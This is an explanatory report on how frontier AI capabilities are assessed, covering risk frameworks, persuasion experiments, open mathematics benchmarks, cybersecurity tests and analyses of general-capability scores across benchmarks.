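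One gap the lists share is their coverage of benefits. OpenAI acknowledges that the abilities it tracks could also lead to cures and better defences, but its thresholds measure only danger. A government using these lists to plan for AI would learn when a model might help a terrorist, but not when one might halve the time needed to find a drug. The OECD scales are more useful for planning, but they stop at human level, so they can't represent a model that predicts protein structures better than any person. None of the lists systematically covers the unusual skills that a new kind of training data could produce.

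### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

Persuasion was a tracked category in the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025), the company now handles it outside the framework, through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported the change under a headline saying that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

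The announcement gives no explicit reason, but the five criteria suggest some. Tests can show that a model changes people's answers to a survey question, but that is far from showing that it could cause thousands of deaths. Propaganda also existed before 2021. Persuasion fits the last criterion worst, because people's beliefs usually shift slowly, which leaves time to respond.

This last point is debatable. A false story that spreads two days before a vote may be corrected within a week, but the election result stands. Propagandists in 2021 also had no model that could talk privately with millions of people and adapt to each of them.

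The EU reached the opposite decision largely because it uses its criteria differently. Samwald and colleagues treat speed and irreversibility as features that make a risk worse, while OpenAI requires a harm to be immediate or irreparable. Under the EU's approach, a slow harm can still qualify if it is large and spreads widely. OpenAI has signed the EU code, so it has to assess manipulation under the code even though its own framework leaves it out.

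### Severe risks or broad effects?

The disagreement over persuasion is part of a larger dispute about how much an assessment should cover. OpenAI sets a high threshold for including a risk so that the worst risks receive attention in proportion to their size. A short list is also practical, because good tests are expensive and a company can prepare specific safeguards against a specific danger. Before releasing a model, developers can measure whether it finds security flaws, whereas its effect on wages depends on what thousands of employers do after the release.

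One objection to short lists is that ordinary abilities may do as much damage. If AI-assisted fraud cost 300 million people $1,000 each, the total would be $300 billion, enough to count as severe by OpenAI's definition. The total would be the same if 10 million people each lost $30,000 in wages, although other people's gains might offset some of that. Neither would clearly meet the other criteria, since fraud predates AI and lost wages build up gradually. In 2023, Steinhardt set a similarly high threshold of around $1 trillion or 10 million lives, but he also included serious disruption to social processes.

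The EU code is meant to do both. Besides the four compulsory risks, companies must look for others affecting public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Examples include risks to mental health, privacy and democratic processes, and risks from the concentration of power. But each company decides which of these apply to its model, and can assess them using looser criteria than measurable tiers. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes the four compulsory risks as needing particular attention, and companies with limited staff will probably treat them that way.

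On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed a more general approach in *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. It wants to base shared thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Using a single number avoids arguments about which abilities to list. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's values, because it calculates them on its own private code. A company could use perplexity to decide when to run a full assessment, but not to identify which abilities to examine.

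How much an assessment should cover depends mainly on the decision it supports. A company deciding whether to release a model next month needs a short list of dangers that it can test for now and that could cause irreversible harm. A government preparing schools, hospitals and courts for the models of 2030 needs a broader list, because most of the effects those institutions notice will come from abilities that companies have no safety reason to measure. Governments will therefore have to pay for much of that testing themselves.

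## How are abilities measured once they exceed those of human experts?

When a model outperforms the experts who mark a test, researchers can't use those experts' answers to measure how far ahead it is. They can instead have models compete with experts, set unsolved problems whose solutions software can check, or compare a model's predictions with facts that emerge later. In 2026, AI models changed people's minds in text conversations more than champion debaters did. In a controlled test on 68 important open problems in mathematics, one model solved two and four others solved none.

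### Why expert answers set a ceiling

A test that uses experts' answers as its answer key can show that a model has caught up with the experts, but it penalises a model for surpassing them. Suppose radiologists mark 1,000 X-rays as showing a fracture or not, and they are wrong about 50 of them. If their answers are used for grading, a model that judged every image correctly would score 95%, while one that made the same 50 mistakes would score 100%.

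Adding experts helps only if they make different mistakes. If three radiologists are each wrong 5% of the time, independently of one another, their majority vote is wrong only about 0.7% of the time. But if a fracture is too faint for any person to see, all three will miss it.

### Contests, checkable answers, costs and consistency

In a direct contest, the rules decide the winner, so nobody has to know the best answer in advance. Chess ratings come from such contests. A player's expected share of the points is

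1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where d is the player's lead in rating points and a draw counts as half a point. A lead of 400 points gives 91%, 800 gives 99% and 1,200 gives 99.9%. Over 100 games against a human champion, a program 800 points ahead would drop about one point, and a program 1,200 points ahead would drop a tenth of a point. The match could hardly tell the two programs apart, so they would have to play each other.

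A rating also measures only average results against particular opponents. Go programs play far better than any person, but researchers have beaten them with simple strategies designed to exploit their weaknesses, as Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr note in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023).

Some problems have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. Perhaps nobody can find the two prime factors of a very large number, but anyone with a computer can check two proposed factors by multiplying them. Epoch AI has a benchmark of 50 unsolved mathematics problems of this kind, each with its own checking program. Most research problems require a general proof, so they don't fit this format. Epoch AI also estimates that 10% to 40% of the 50 problems have no solution of the required form, as Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). It removed two problems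 in July 2026 because their programs might not recognise a correct solution.

Cost and time can distinguish models that reach the same result. If one model solves every problem on a test for $200 each and another does so for $20, their scores are equal but the second is much more useful. The cost has to include failed attempts, so if a model succeeds once in three attempts at $300 each, the solution costs $900. Costs are harder to compare over time because prices also change for commercial reasons, and later models may have learned published solutions in training.

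Researchers can also check whether a model's answers are consistent with one another. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup, it should give the team at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives a lower figure, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although researchers can't tell which from this check alone.

Fluri and colleagues applied this idea to Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program that rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling doesn't change who should win, so the program's rating should stay the same. In tests on 200,000 such positions, the ratings differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. In a position from a real master-level game, the program gave Black a 68% chance of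 winning and recommended a move, but after that move it gave Black no chance.

Letting the program search eight times as many positions cut the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that looked for inconsistencies found up to nine times as many as random sampling did. A low failure rate on ordinary cases may therefore understate how often the model would fail if someone were trying to make it fail.

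A consistent model can still be useless. A program that rated every chess position as a draw would pass all these checks.

### Mathematics: 68 open problems

The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that an OpenAI manager was wrong to announce in October 2025 that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had found existing papers with solutions that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing the problems, had missed.

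AI models have since solved problems that really were open. But Adamczewski and Bloom, drawing on a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, argue that announced successes are poor evidence of a model's capability. Companies rarely report their failures, their costs or how much help people gave. Different companies also test their models on different problems, and a solution may draw heavily on published work.

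FrontierMath Erdős is meant to avoid most of these difficulties. Bloom chose 65 of the 652 unsolved problems listed on his website, which became 68 separate statements. He chose problems that he considered interesting and difficult, and whose solutions would each merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person found them. The comparison group is therefore every mathematician who has tried and failed to solve these problems, though nobody knows how many there were or how long they spent.

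A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per statement, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access or human help, but it can search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 statements, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none. With so few successes, the percentage is uncertain. If every statement were equally hard, the 95% confidence interval for Astra's success rate would be about 0.4% to 10%, and a model as good as Astra would settle none about 13% of the time.

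Astra solved the same two problems every time it tried them, which suggests that its lead wasn't luck. The table includes these repeat attempts, some of which had larger budgets or a different setup.

| Problem | Subject | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
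| 74 | Networks that are almost two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Prime factors of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Trees inside dense networks | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Networks that avoid a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of positive whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4, 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in any such set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that, for any fraction one chooses, some large set has a largest number below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

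Astra first disproved this conjecture during the main run, but Adamczewski and Bloom left the disproof out of the score because it cost $405, over the $300 limit. They had calculated Astra's costs during the run using an older model's prices, which gave it almost twice the intended budget.

All attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems settled. The main run cost about $10,000 per problem. All 172 attempts on 56 of the other statements failed, so spending more produced only a few more solutions.

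The results may understate Astra's mathematical ability because writing a proof in Lean can be much harder than finding it. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures earlier in 2026, the written proof was 18 pages long. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a result that the written proof could cite, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

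A percentage also means little without knowing how the problems were chosen. An earlier AI agent settled nine of 353 Erdős statements, or 2.5%, which is close to Astra's 3%. But those 353 were the ones volunteers had already translated into Lean, and they included variants and separate parts of problems.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each family counts as one solved problem, the model solved about 9% of them.

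About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If the same share holds for the 372 families, about 156 of them have a Lean proof, or 4% of the problems. Neither figure is comparable with Astra's 3%, because the problems differ and OpenAI hasn't published the ones its model failed to solve.

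OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and the other two depended on it. The company also revised 14 more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The error rate across all 722 manuscripts is unknown, because nobody has carefully checked most of those that lack a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

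Experts could estimate the error rate by checking a random sample. If they found serious errors in 5 of 50 manuscripts, the rate would be about 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 22%. Checking even a sample would take a lot of work. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found only seven of interest, with one formally verified. Another mathematician found a paper on one of his favourite problems so hard to understand that he would have thrown it away as a journal editor, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026).

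The proof checker Lean can confirm a proof that no person can follow, which makes it very useful for measuring mathematical ability beyond human level. But people still have to check that the statement in Lean matches the original problem and decide whether the result matters.

Evaluators may also have to find out where a model's ideas came from. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI reported that its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and that formalising and verifying it took another 17. Two mathematicians working on the problem alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas, which the company denies. If they are right, the proof could still be correct, but it would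 be much weaker evidence of what the model can do by itself.

### Persuasion: debate champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated how far they agreed with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically for 14 minutes, with a person or an AI model, without being told which, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

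The table shows how many points each group moved opinions relative to the control group.

| Persuaders | Preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Chose the issues, 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
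| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. Every group except the public competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but it didn't significantly improve their results. The highest estimate for any individual was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with 13.9 for AI.

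AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from speed. The models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the coached debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human length and speed, they did no better than the debaters. The limit also cut factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

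Whether this counts as superhuman persuasion therefore depends on the question being asked. AI changes more minds per conversation under these conditions, which is what matters to someone running a text campaign. But there is no evidence that it chooses its words better than a champion debater. Its advantage might shrink in speech, because one of the models' messages would take about two minutes to say at an ordinary 150 words a minute.

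The experiment's rules also favoured a fast writer. People couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply. These rules kept AI-written text out of the human conversations, but a professional working online could paste in prepared text and type while waiting.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence.

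By September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human canvassers' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a long conversation with a stranger. The experiments therefore can't show how AI compares with a friend, a doctor or an experienced negotiator, or how many people would keep reading such messages outside a study.

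### Computer security

Testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, can let a model attack a simulated network and record how far it gets. Long attacks can reveal differences between models that look almost equal on short tasks. In a 20-step attack, a model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time completes the whole attack 36% of the time, while a model that succeeds at each step 99% of the time completes it 82% of the time.

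To show that a model is better than experts, testers have to give experts the same network, tools and time. Success against a simulation with no human defenders is also weak evidence that the model would succeed against a well-defended company, whose staff may notice the attack halfway through.

Evidence from outside the laboratory points to large effects. In June 2026, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anthropic had announced in April that the model could find flaws on its own and that its partners were already using it to fix them.

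The timing suggests that AI caused much of the increase, but the total doesn't show who found each flaw. Some organisations may have searched harder or published a backlog. The total also doesn't show whether experts would have missed these flaws, since they may never have had time to look for them.

A fairer comparison would give experts and a model the same code and have each list the flaws they find. Testers could then estimate the unknown total number of flaws from the overlap between the two lists. Suppose the experts find 40 real flaws, the model finds 60, and 30 are on both lists. The model found three-quarters of the experts' flaws. If it found about the same share of all flaws, the code contains about 60 / 0.75 = 80, and the experts found half of them. The true total is probably higher, because the experts and the model both tend to find the easy flaws.

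### AI research

By the end of 2025, the best model had scored 1.13 on RE-Bench's machine-learning problems, where a strong human solution scores 1. This result is superhuman relative to those solutions, but it doesn't show whether the model can work out which problems are worth solving, as a researcher must, because someone else had already chosen each problem and decided how to score it.

Research also involves learning from failures, and a researcher who didn't would waste many experiments. Epoch AI tested whether models learn from experience by having them play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, repeatedly. In July 2026, it found little evidence that they improved with practice, though results from a board game may not carry over to laboratory research.

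Anthropic and OpenAI can also measure the share of their research that models do, for example by counting the code that models write or the projects they lead. These figures measure activity, and the projects that models lead may be easier or less valuable than those that people lead. METR's estimate that Anthropic had been improving its models about twice as fast as before comes closer to measuring results. But it covers the company's people, models and computers together, so it can't show that the models are better researchers than the staff.

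To measure AI's contribution more directly, a company could randomly choose which of several similar projects may use AI, then have reviewers judge the results without knowing which projects used it. If 20 projects with AI produced 12 useful findings and 20 without it produced 8, the AI group's output would be 50% higher, but with so few projects the difference could easily be due to chance.

Mathematicians have tried a version of blind review in a project called First Proof. They set problems they had already solved but not published, and 30 expert referees marked 39 submissions from AI systems without knowing which system wrote each one. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade, according to Adamczewski and Bloom. The same method would work for AI research. But the referees have to start again with every new system, and they may undervalue a good result they don't understand.

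### Visual perception

Testers can avoid the problem with expert-marked X-rays by using a more detailed scan to establish who has a fracture, but they have to choose carefully whom to scan. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a fracture. Radiologists suspect a fracture in 145 patients, 85 of whom have one, and send all 145 for a scan. A model finds the same 85 fractures and ten more. Those ten patients never had a scan, so the hospital's records count them as false alarms, and the model gets a worse score for correctly identifying them.

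The testers therefore also have to scan every patient whom only the model flags. To estimate how many fractures the model and the experts both missed, they need to scan a random sample of the remaining patients. If there were five such fractures among roughly 840 patients, a sample of 100 would contain fewer than one on average, so an accurate estimate would require a very large study.

Working out where a photograph was taken is easier to test because the camera can record the true position. Testers remove that record from the file, use new photographs that aren't online, and give people and models the same amount of time. They should report the median error as well as the average, because a single photograph placed on the wrong continent can distort the average.

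Researchers can measure a visual ability that people lack if the correct answers are already on record. In 2018, researchers at Google reported that a neural network could tell whether a photograph of the back of an eye came from a man or a woman. Eye doctors can't reliably do this, but the researchers could check the network's answers against patients' records.

Models may also fail at things that people find easy, as their inaccurate mouse clicks in earlier computer-use tests showed. An average score can hide such weaknesses. Suppose a test has 90 difficult medical images and 10 that anyone could judge. A model that gets 88 of the difficult ones and 5 of the easy ones scores 93%, while a specialist who gets 80 and 10 scores 90%. A hospital would need to know that the model misses half of the easy ones, despite its higher score.

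### Forecasting an ability that no person has

A forecast about such an ability can specify a result instead of a comparison with people. For example, a forecaster might give a 60% chance that by the end of 2027, a publicly sold model will settle at least 10% of the FrontierMath Erdős statements that nobody had settled before its training data ended. The model would have one attempt at each statement and $300 per attempt at published prices.

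The forecaster would have little past data to extend, because only one of the first five models scored above zero. The extra attempts help a little, because they show that Astra could settle five statements with more money and tries. A model that cost less to run might therefore settle several within the standard budget.

Testers can also compare a new model with an older model instead of with humans. A forecaster might predict that a model released in 2028 will beat GPT-6 Astra in 75% of contests on a stated task, which corresponds to a lead of about 190 points on the chess scale. This works only if testers can still run the older model in its original form, so a model with public weights is a safer choice.

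For unfamiliar data, a forecast can compare a model with a simple rule. Suppose a model studies a company's network traffic and estimates the chance that each computer will turn out to be infected, which happens to 2% of them. Assigning every computer a 2% chance gives an average Brier score of 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. The model's improvement over this rule is

skill = 1 − (model's Brier score / rule's Brier score).

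A Brier score of 0.0118 gives a skill of about 0.4. The forecaster can predict when a model will first reach that level on next year's traffic, even though no person could read the data well enough to compete. The forecaster should also record how well the best existing security software does on the same computers, because a model can easily beat the 2% rule and still be worse than a product the company already owns.

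## What does a general intelligence score leave out?

A general intelligence score leaves out a model's pattern of strengths and weaknesses, and any ability that its tests don't cover. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so a single score can rank them fairly accurately on text, code and mathematics. The ranking might be quite different for reading X-rays or answering the telephone. Points on the scale also have no fixed size, so a ten-point gain may mean more at one end than at the other.

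### The case for a single score

Epoch AI compared how models rank on 17 benchmarks (its description of the method gives 15). It used rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. The median correlation across all pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. With five models, the correlation is 0.7 if, for example, the third-best model on one benchmark comes first on the other and the rest keep their order.

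Pairs of benchmarks from the same category, such as two mathematics tests, had a median correlation of 0.79, only slightly higher than the 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A model's rank in mathematics is therefore a good guide to its rank in coding.

Combining many benchmarks also reduces the effect of faults in any one of them, such as wrong answer keys or questions that leaked into the training data. Kearns (2025) makes this argument in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Combining benchmarks reduces the effect of a fault only if they don't all share it.

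### One large component and a small one

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a way to find out how many numbers it takes to summarise a table of benchmark scores. The analyst first rescales the benchmarks so that each has the same average and spread. An algorithm then finds the weighted sum of the scores that spreads the models out as much as possible, which is the first component. The second component is the weighted sum that spreads the models out most while being uncorrelated with the first.

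If every pair of K benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the total variation is

share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K.

If 12 benchmarks all correlate with one another at 0.79, the first component explains 81% of the variance. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports a share of 79.4% for 12 benchmarks with an average correlation of 0.79. A large first component therefore mostly restates that the benchmarks correlate, and people shouldn't count it as separate evidence.

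Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first principal component accounts for about half the variation in the data behind Epoch's index. The benchmarks that contribute most to this component all have positive weights of similar size, so a model gets a high value by doing well across those benchmarks.

The second component is only borderline significant. It has positive weights for agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, in which a model takes many steps to reach a goal. Its weights are negative for questions about videos, a visual physics test and research-level mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which explains the "Claudiness" in the title, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI filled in missing scores from the scores of similar models, so both components are approximate.

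Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component, and benchmark scores would look much the same under either. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability controls performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work to improve each one.

The difference between these worlds affects forecasts for new modalities. In the deep world, better reasoning about text should also help a model read X-rays or network traffic, whereas in the contingent world those skills improve only if someone pays for the data and training. Epoch AI takes Claude's unusual profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics. An unusual test that no developer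 had trained for would provide better evidence, but outsiders can't confirm that a test qualifies because they don't know what the training data included.

### Does the first component measure general intelligence?

In a school with pupils aged 5 to 15, the ones with bigger feet read better, because both feet and reading skill grow with age. Similarly, an AI model from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 on almost any test. Scores on different tests will therefore be highly correlated in a collection of models that spans several years, even if the abilities they measure have little to do with each other.

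Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove this effect. He collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but 58% of the possible scores were missing, so his main analysis covers 19 models and five benchmarks. For each benchmark, he fitted a straight line to the scores over time and used only each model's distance above or below that line. He also analysed shorter periods separately.

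| Models | First component's share |
|---|---|
| All 19, original scores | 90% |
| All 19, trend over time removed | 77% |
| 7 from March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% |
| 7 from April to September 2024 | 77% |

Models that did unusually well for their release date on one benchmark usually did so on the others too, so the general component is not just a side effect of progress over time. In tests of people, the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation. The higher share for models doesn't mean they are more generally intelligent than people, because the models range from very weak to very strong and their developers train them on much of the same text.

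Krakauer interprets the fall from 92% to 77% as a sign that models have begun to specialise. Each period has seven models, so the difference could easily depend on which ones he included. The share is even lower, at 64%, for models released since September 2024, but that figure comes from only four models. When he tested each component against randomly shuffled scores, no second component was larger than chance would produce.

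He also argues that models trade one skill for another, because most correlations between benchmarks turn negative after he subtracts the first component. But much of this follows from arithmetic. Because the benchmarks have nearly equal weights, a model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, so a model that is above average on one benchmark must be below average on others. With five benchmarks, this alone gives an average correlation of about −0.25, and he found −0.24. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics was still positively correlated with hard science questions, and school arithmetic with short programming tasks.

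Adjusting for release date also weakened the general factor in Zhu's data, which then explained 59.6% of the variation that the benchmarks share, down from 74.5%. Adjusting for model size has a similar effect. Kearns argues that the general factor is often a proxy for size, and in his later work, which Zhu cites, removing the predicted effect of size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

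The benchmarks still have a common factor after each of these corrections, but it needn't be a single mental ability. Krakauer borrows a distinction from research on human intelligence between a statistical pattern in test scores and a mental cause of that pattern. The evidence for the pattern is strong, but its cause could equally be shared training data, similar training methods or the size of a company's budget.

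Researchers also disagree about how many factors there are. According to Zhu, one team found three factors among 29 models and another found eight among 60, partly because they used different rules for which factors to keep. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that accounts for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. It treats this partly as a weakness of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

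### Abilities that no test covers

Suppose a score is the average of three tests, and a clinic is choosing between two models.

| Ability | Counted in the score? | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Yes | 90 | 70 |
| Mathematics | Yes | 80 | 80 |
| Science questions | Yes | 70 | 90 |
| **General score** | | **80** | **80** |
| Reading X-rays | No | 85 | 40 |
| Answering the telephone | No | 35 | 80 |

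The average hides how the models differ in coding and science, but the clinic could see this in the separate results. The three tests don't show how the models differ in reading X-rays and answering the telephone, which matters more to a clinic.

A high correlation between the three tests isn't enough to infer the models' X-ray scores. Suppose four models score 50, 60, 70 and 80 on all three tests, so that the correlations are perfect and the first component accounts for all the variation. Their X-ray scores could also be 50, 60, 70 and 80, or the same numbers in reverse order, or 5 for every model. The correlations between the three tests would be the same in each case, because the X-ray scores aren't used to calculate them.

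New benchmarks have usually correlated with old ones, so it is reasonable to expect a single score to reflect performance on another coding test. It is much less reasonable to expect this for live speech or protein sequences, because most of the benchmarks in these analyses use text. Zhu left the only multimodal benchmark out of his main analysis because requiring a score on it would have cut the number of models from 96 to at most 66. All five benchmarks in Krakauer's main analysis consist of text.

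PCA and similar methods can also miss an ability that a test covers. The ADeLe Team, which developed a rival method, points out that they work from differences between models, so they can't detect an ability that all the models have or all of them lack. If every model scored zero on a test of learning from experience, the test would have no influence on the components, even though the missing ability would matter a great deal to an employer.

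Specialist models do badly on general scores for a related reason. *Frontier Lag* (2026) quotes Epoch AI's warning that narrow models may get low scores on its index "despite being very capable within their domain". The DNA model Evo 2, for instance, would fail most of the index's benchmarks.

Combining scores for how models affect their users causes similar problems. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), GLM-5.2 ranked near the bottom on the pooled measures of positive behaviour but first on those for supporting creativity. Giving each benchmark equal weight also changed parts of the ranking. A school that chose a model for creative writing by overall score alone could reject the most suitable one.

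### Does a benchmark measure what it claims to?

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it claims to measure. A mathematics exam written in long, complicated sentences partly measures reading, so a low mark might not mean the student is bad at mathematics. Zhu cites a review of 445 AI benchmarks, of which only 53.4% presented any evidence of construct validity.

Zhu looked at four benchmarks meant to represent paid professional work or tasks with many steps. He reasoned that if they measure something beyond general test-taking, they should correlate with each other more strongly than their correlations with the other tests would explain. They didn't, so they formed no separate factor.

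He then hid each of the four in turn and predicted models' scores on it from the other 11 benchmarks. Summarising those 11 with three numbers instead of one reduced the average squared error by 0.037 (95% confidence interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where predicting the average score for every model gives an error of about 1. The improvement is small and held only for the linear prediction methods, which fitted best. With methods based on decision trees, a single number gave better predictions.

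These two results concern different questions, so they don't conflict. Using three numbers instead of one also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, so the extra information wasn't specific to paid work. A single score loses some useful detail about all 12 benchmarks, but that is no reason to believe that a benchmark labelled "professional work" measures a separate professional ability.

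The ADeLe Team checked the validity of 14 benchmarks by comparing the abilities they claimed to measure with the ones their questions tested. SciBench, a set of science problems, had the best match, at 40%. Nine benchmarks, including law and university entrance exams, scored 0%. The team designed both the categories and the standard for a match, so other researchers using different ones might get less severe results.

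### Replacing one number with several

A single scale can't represent both people and models well. Most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. If one number determined performance on both, whoever did better on the puzzles would also do better on the science questions.

An August 2026 extension of Epoch AI's index scores each model on four skills, and each benchmark tests its own mix of them. The extension also includes groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts.

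| Skill | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles | Probably above average adults, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Probably above every group |
| Long tasks with many steps | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question-answering tests | Unknown, because nobody has tested recent models |

The science result partly reflects how much the models can recall. On one chemistry test, human experts scored 43% and the best model 81%, but answering questions from across the field is only a small part of a chemist's work.

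The four skills also depend on assumptions. Only 6% of possible scores were available, and without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the software produced different sets of skills. The final version assumes, for instance, that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that each new model in a family is probably better than the last. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed some of the human groups differently.

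The formula also lets a strong skill make up for a weak one. That may be realistic for an exam with varied questions, but a telephone assistant that can't understand speech will fail even if it scores well on chemistry.

The ADeLe Team's method, AI evaluation with Demand Levels, starts from the tasks instead of the scores. The team uses written scales to rate how much a question demands of each of 18 abilities, including attention, reasoning and knowledge of particular sciences. It then finds the level of each demand at which a model starts to fail. Suppose a model can handle reasoning up to level 5 but chemistry only up to level 2. It will probably fail a question that needs level 3 in both, and comparing the levels shows that chemistry is the reason.

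The team used such profiles to predict which questions 15 models would get right on types of task that the prediction method hadn't seen. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the method gave the first a higher chance of success 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. A general score can't be used to tell the two questions apart without an estimate of each question's difficulty.

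These results come from the method's own developers and cover models only up to OpenAI's o1, from 2024. The first version is for language models, so the team would have to add scales for images, sound or physical tasks. Choosing the abilities in advance lets the team include ones that all models lack. For example, it can include a scale for learning from experience even if every model is at the bottom of it. But the team can still leave out an ability that nobody has thought of.

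### Tests designed to capture generality

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI series of tests, argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill rather than intelligence, because a developer can make a model skilled at a task by training it on enough data. His tests therefore use unfamiliar puzzles. In ARC-AGI-3, a model gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and goals of small game-like environments by trial and error.

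People can solve all of the environments. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best leading model scored 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% on the same day with a different one, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The second harness used features designed by OpenAI to manage what the model keeps in its working memory.

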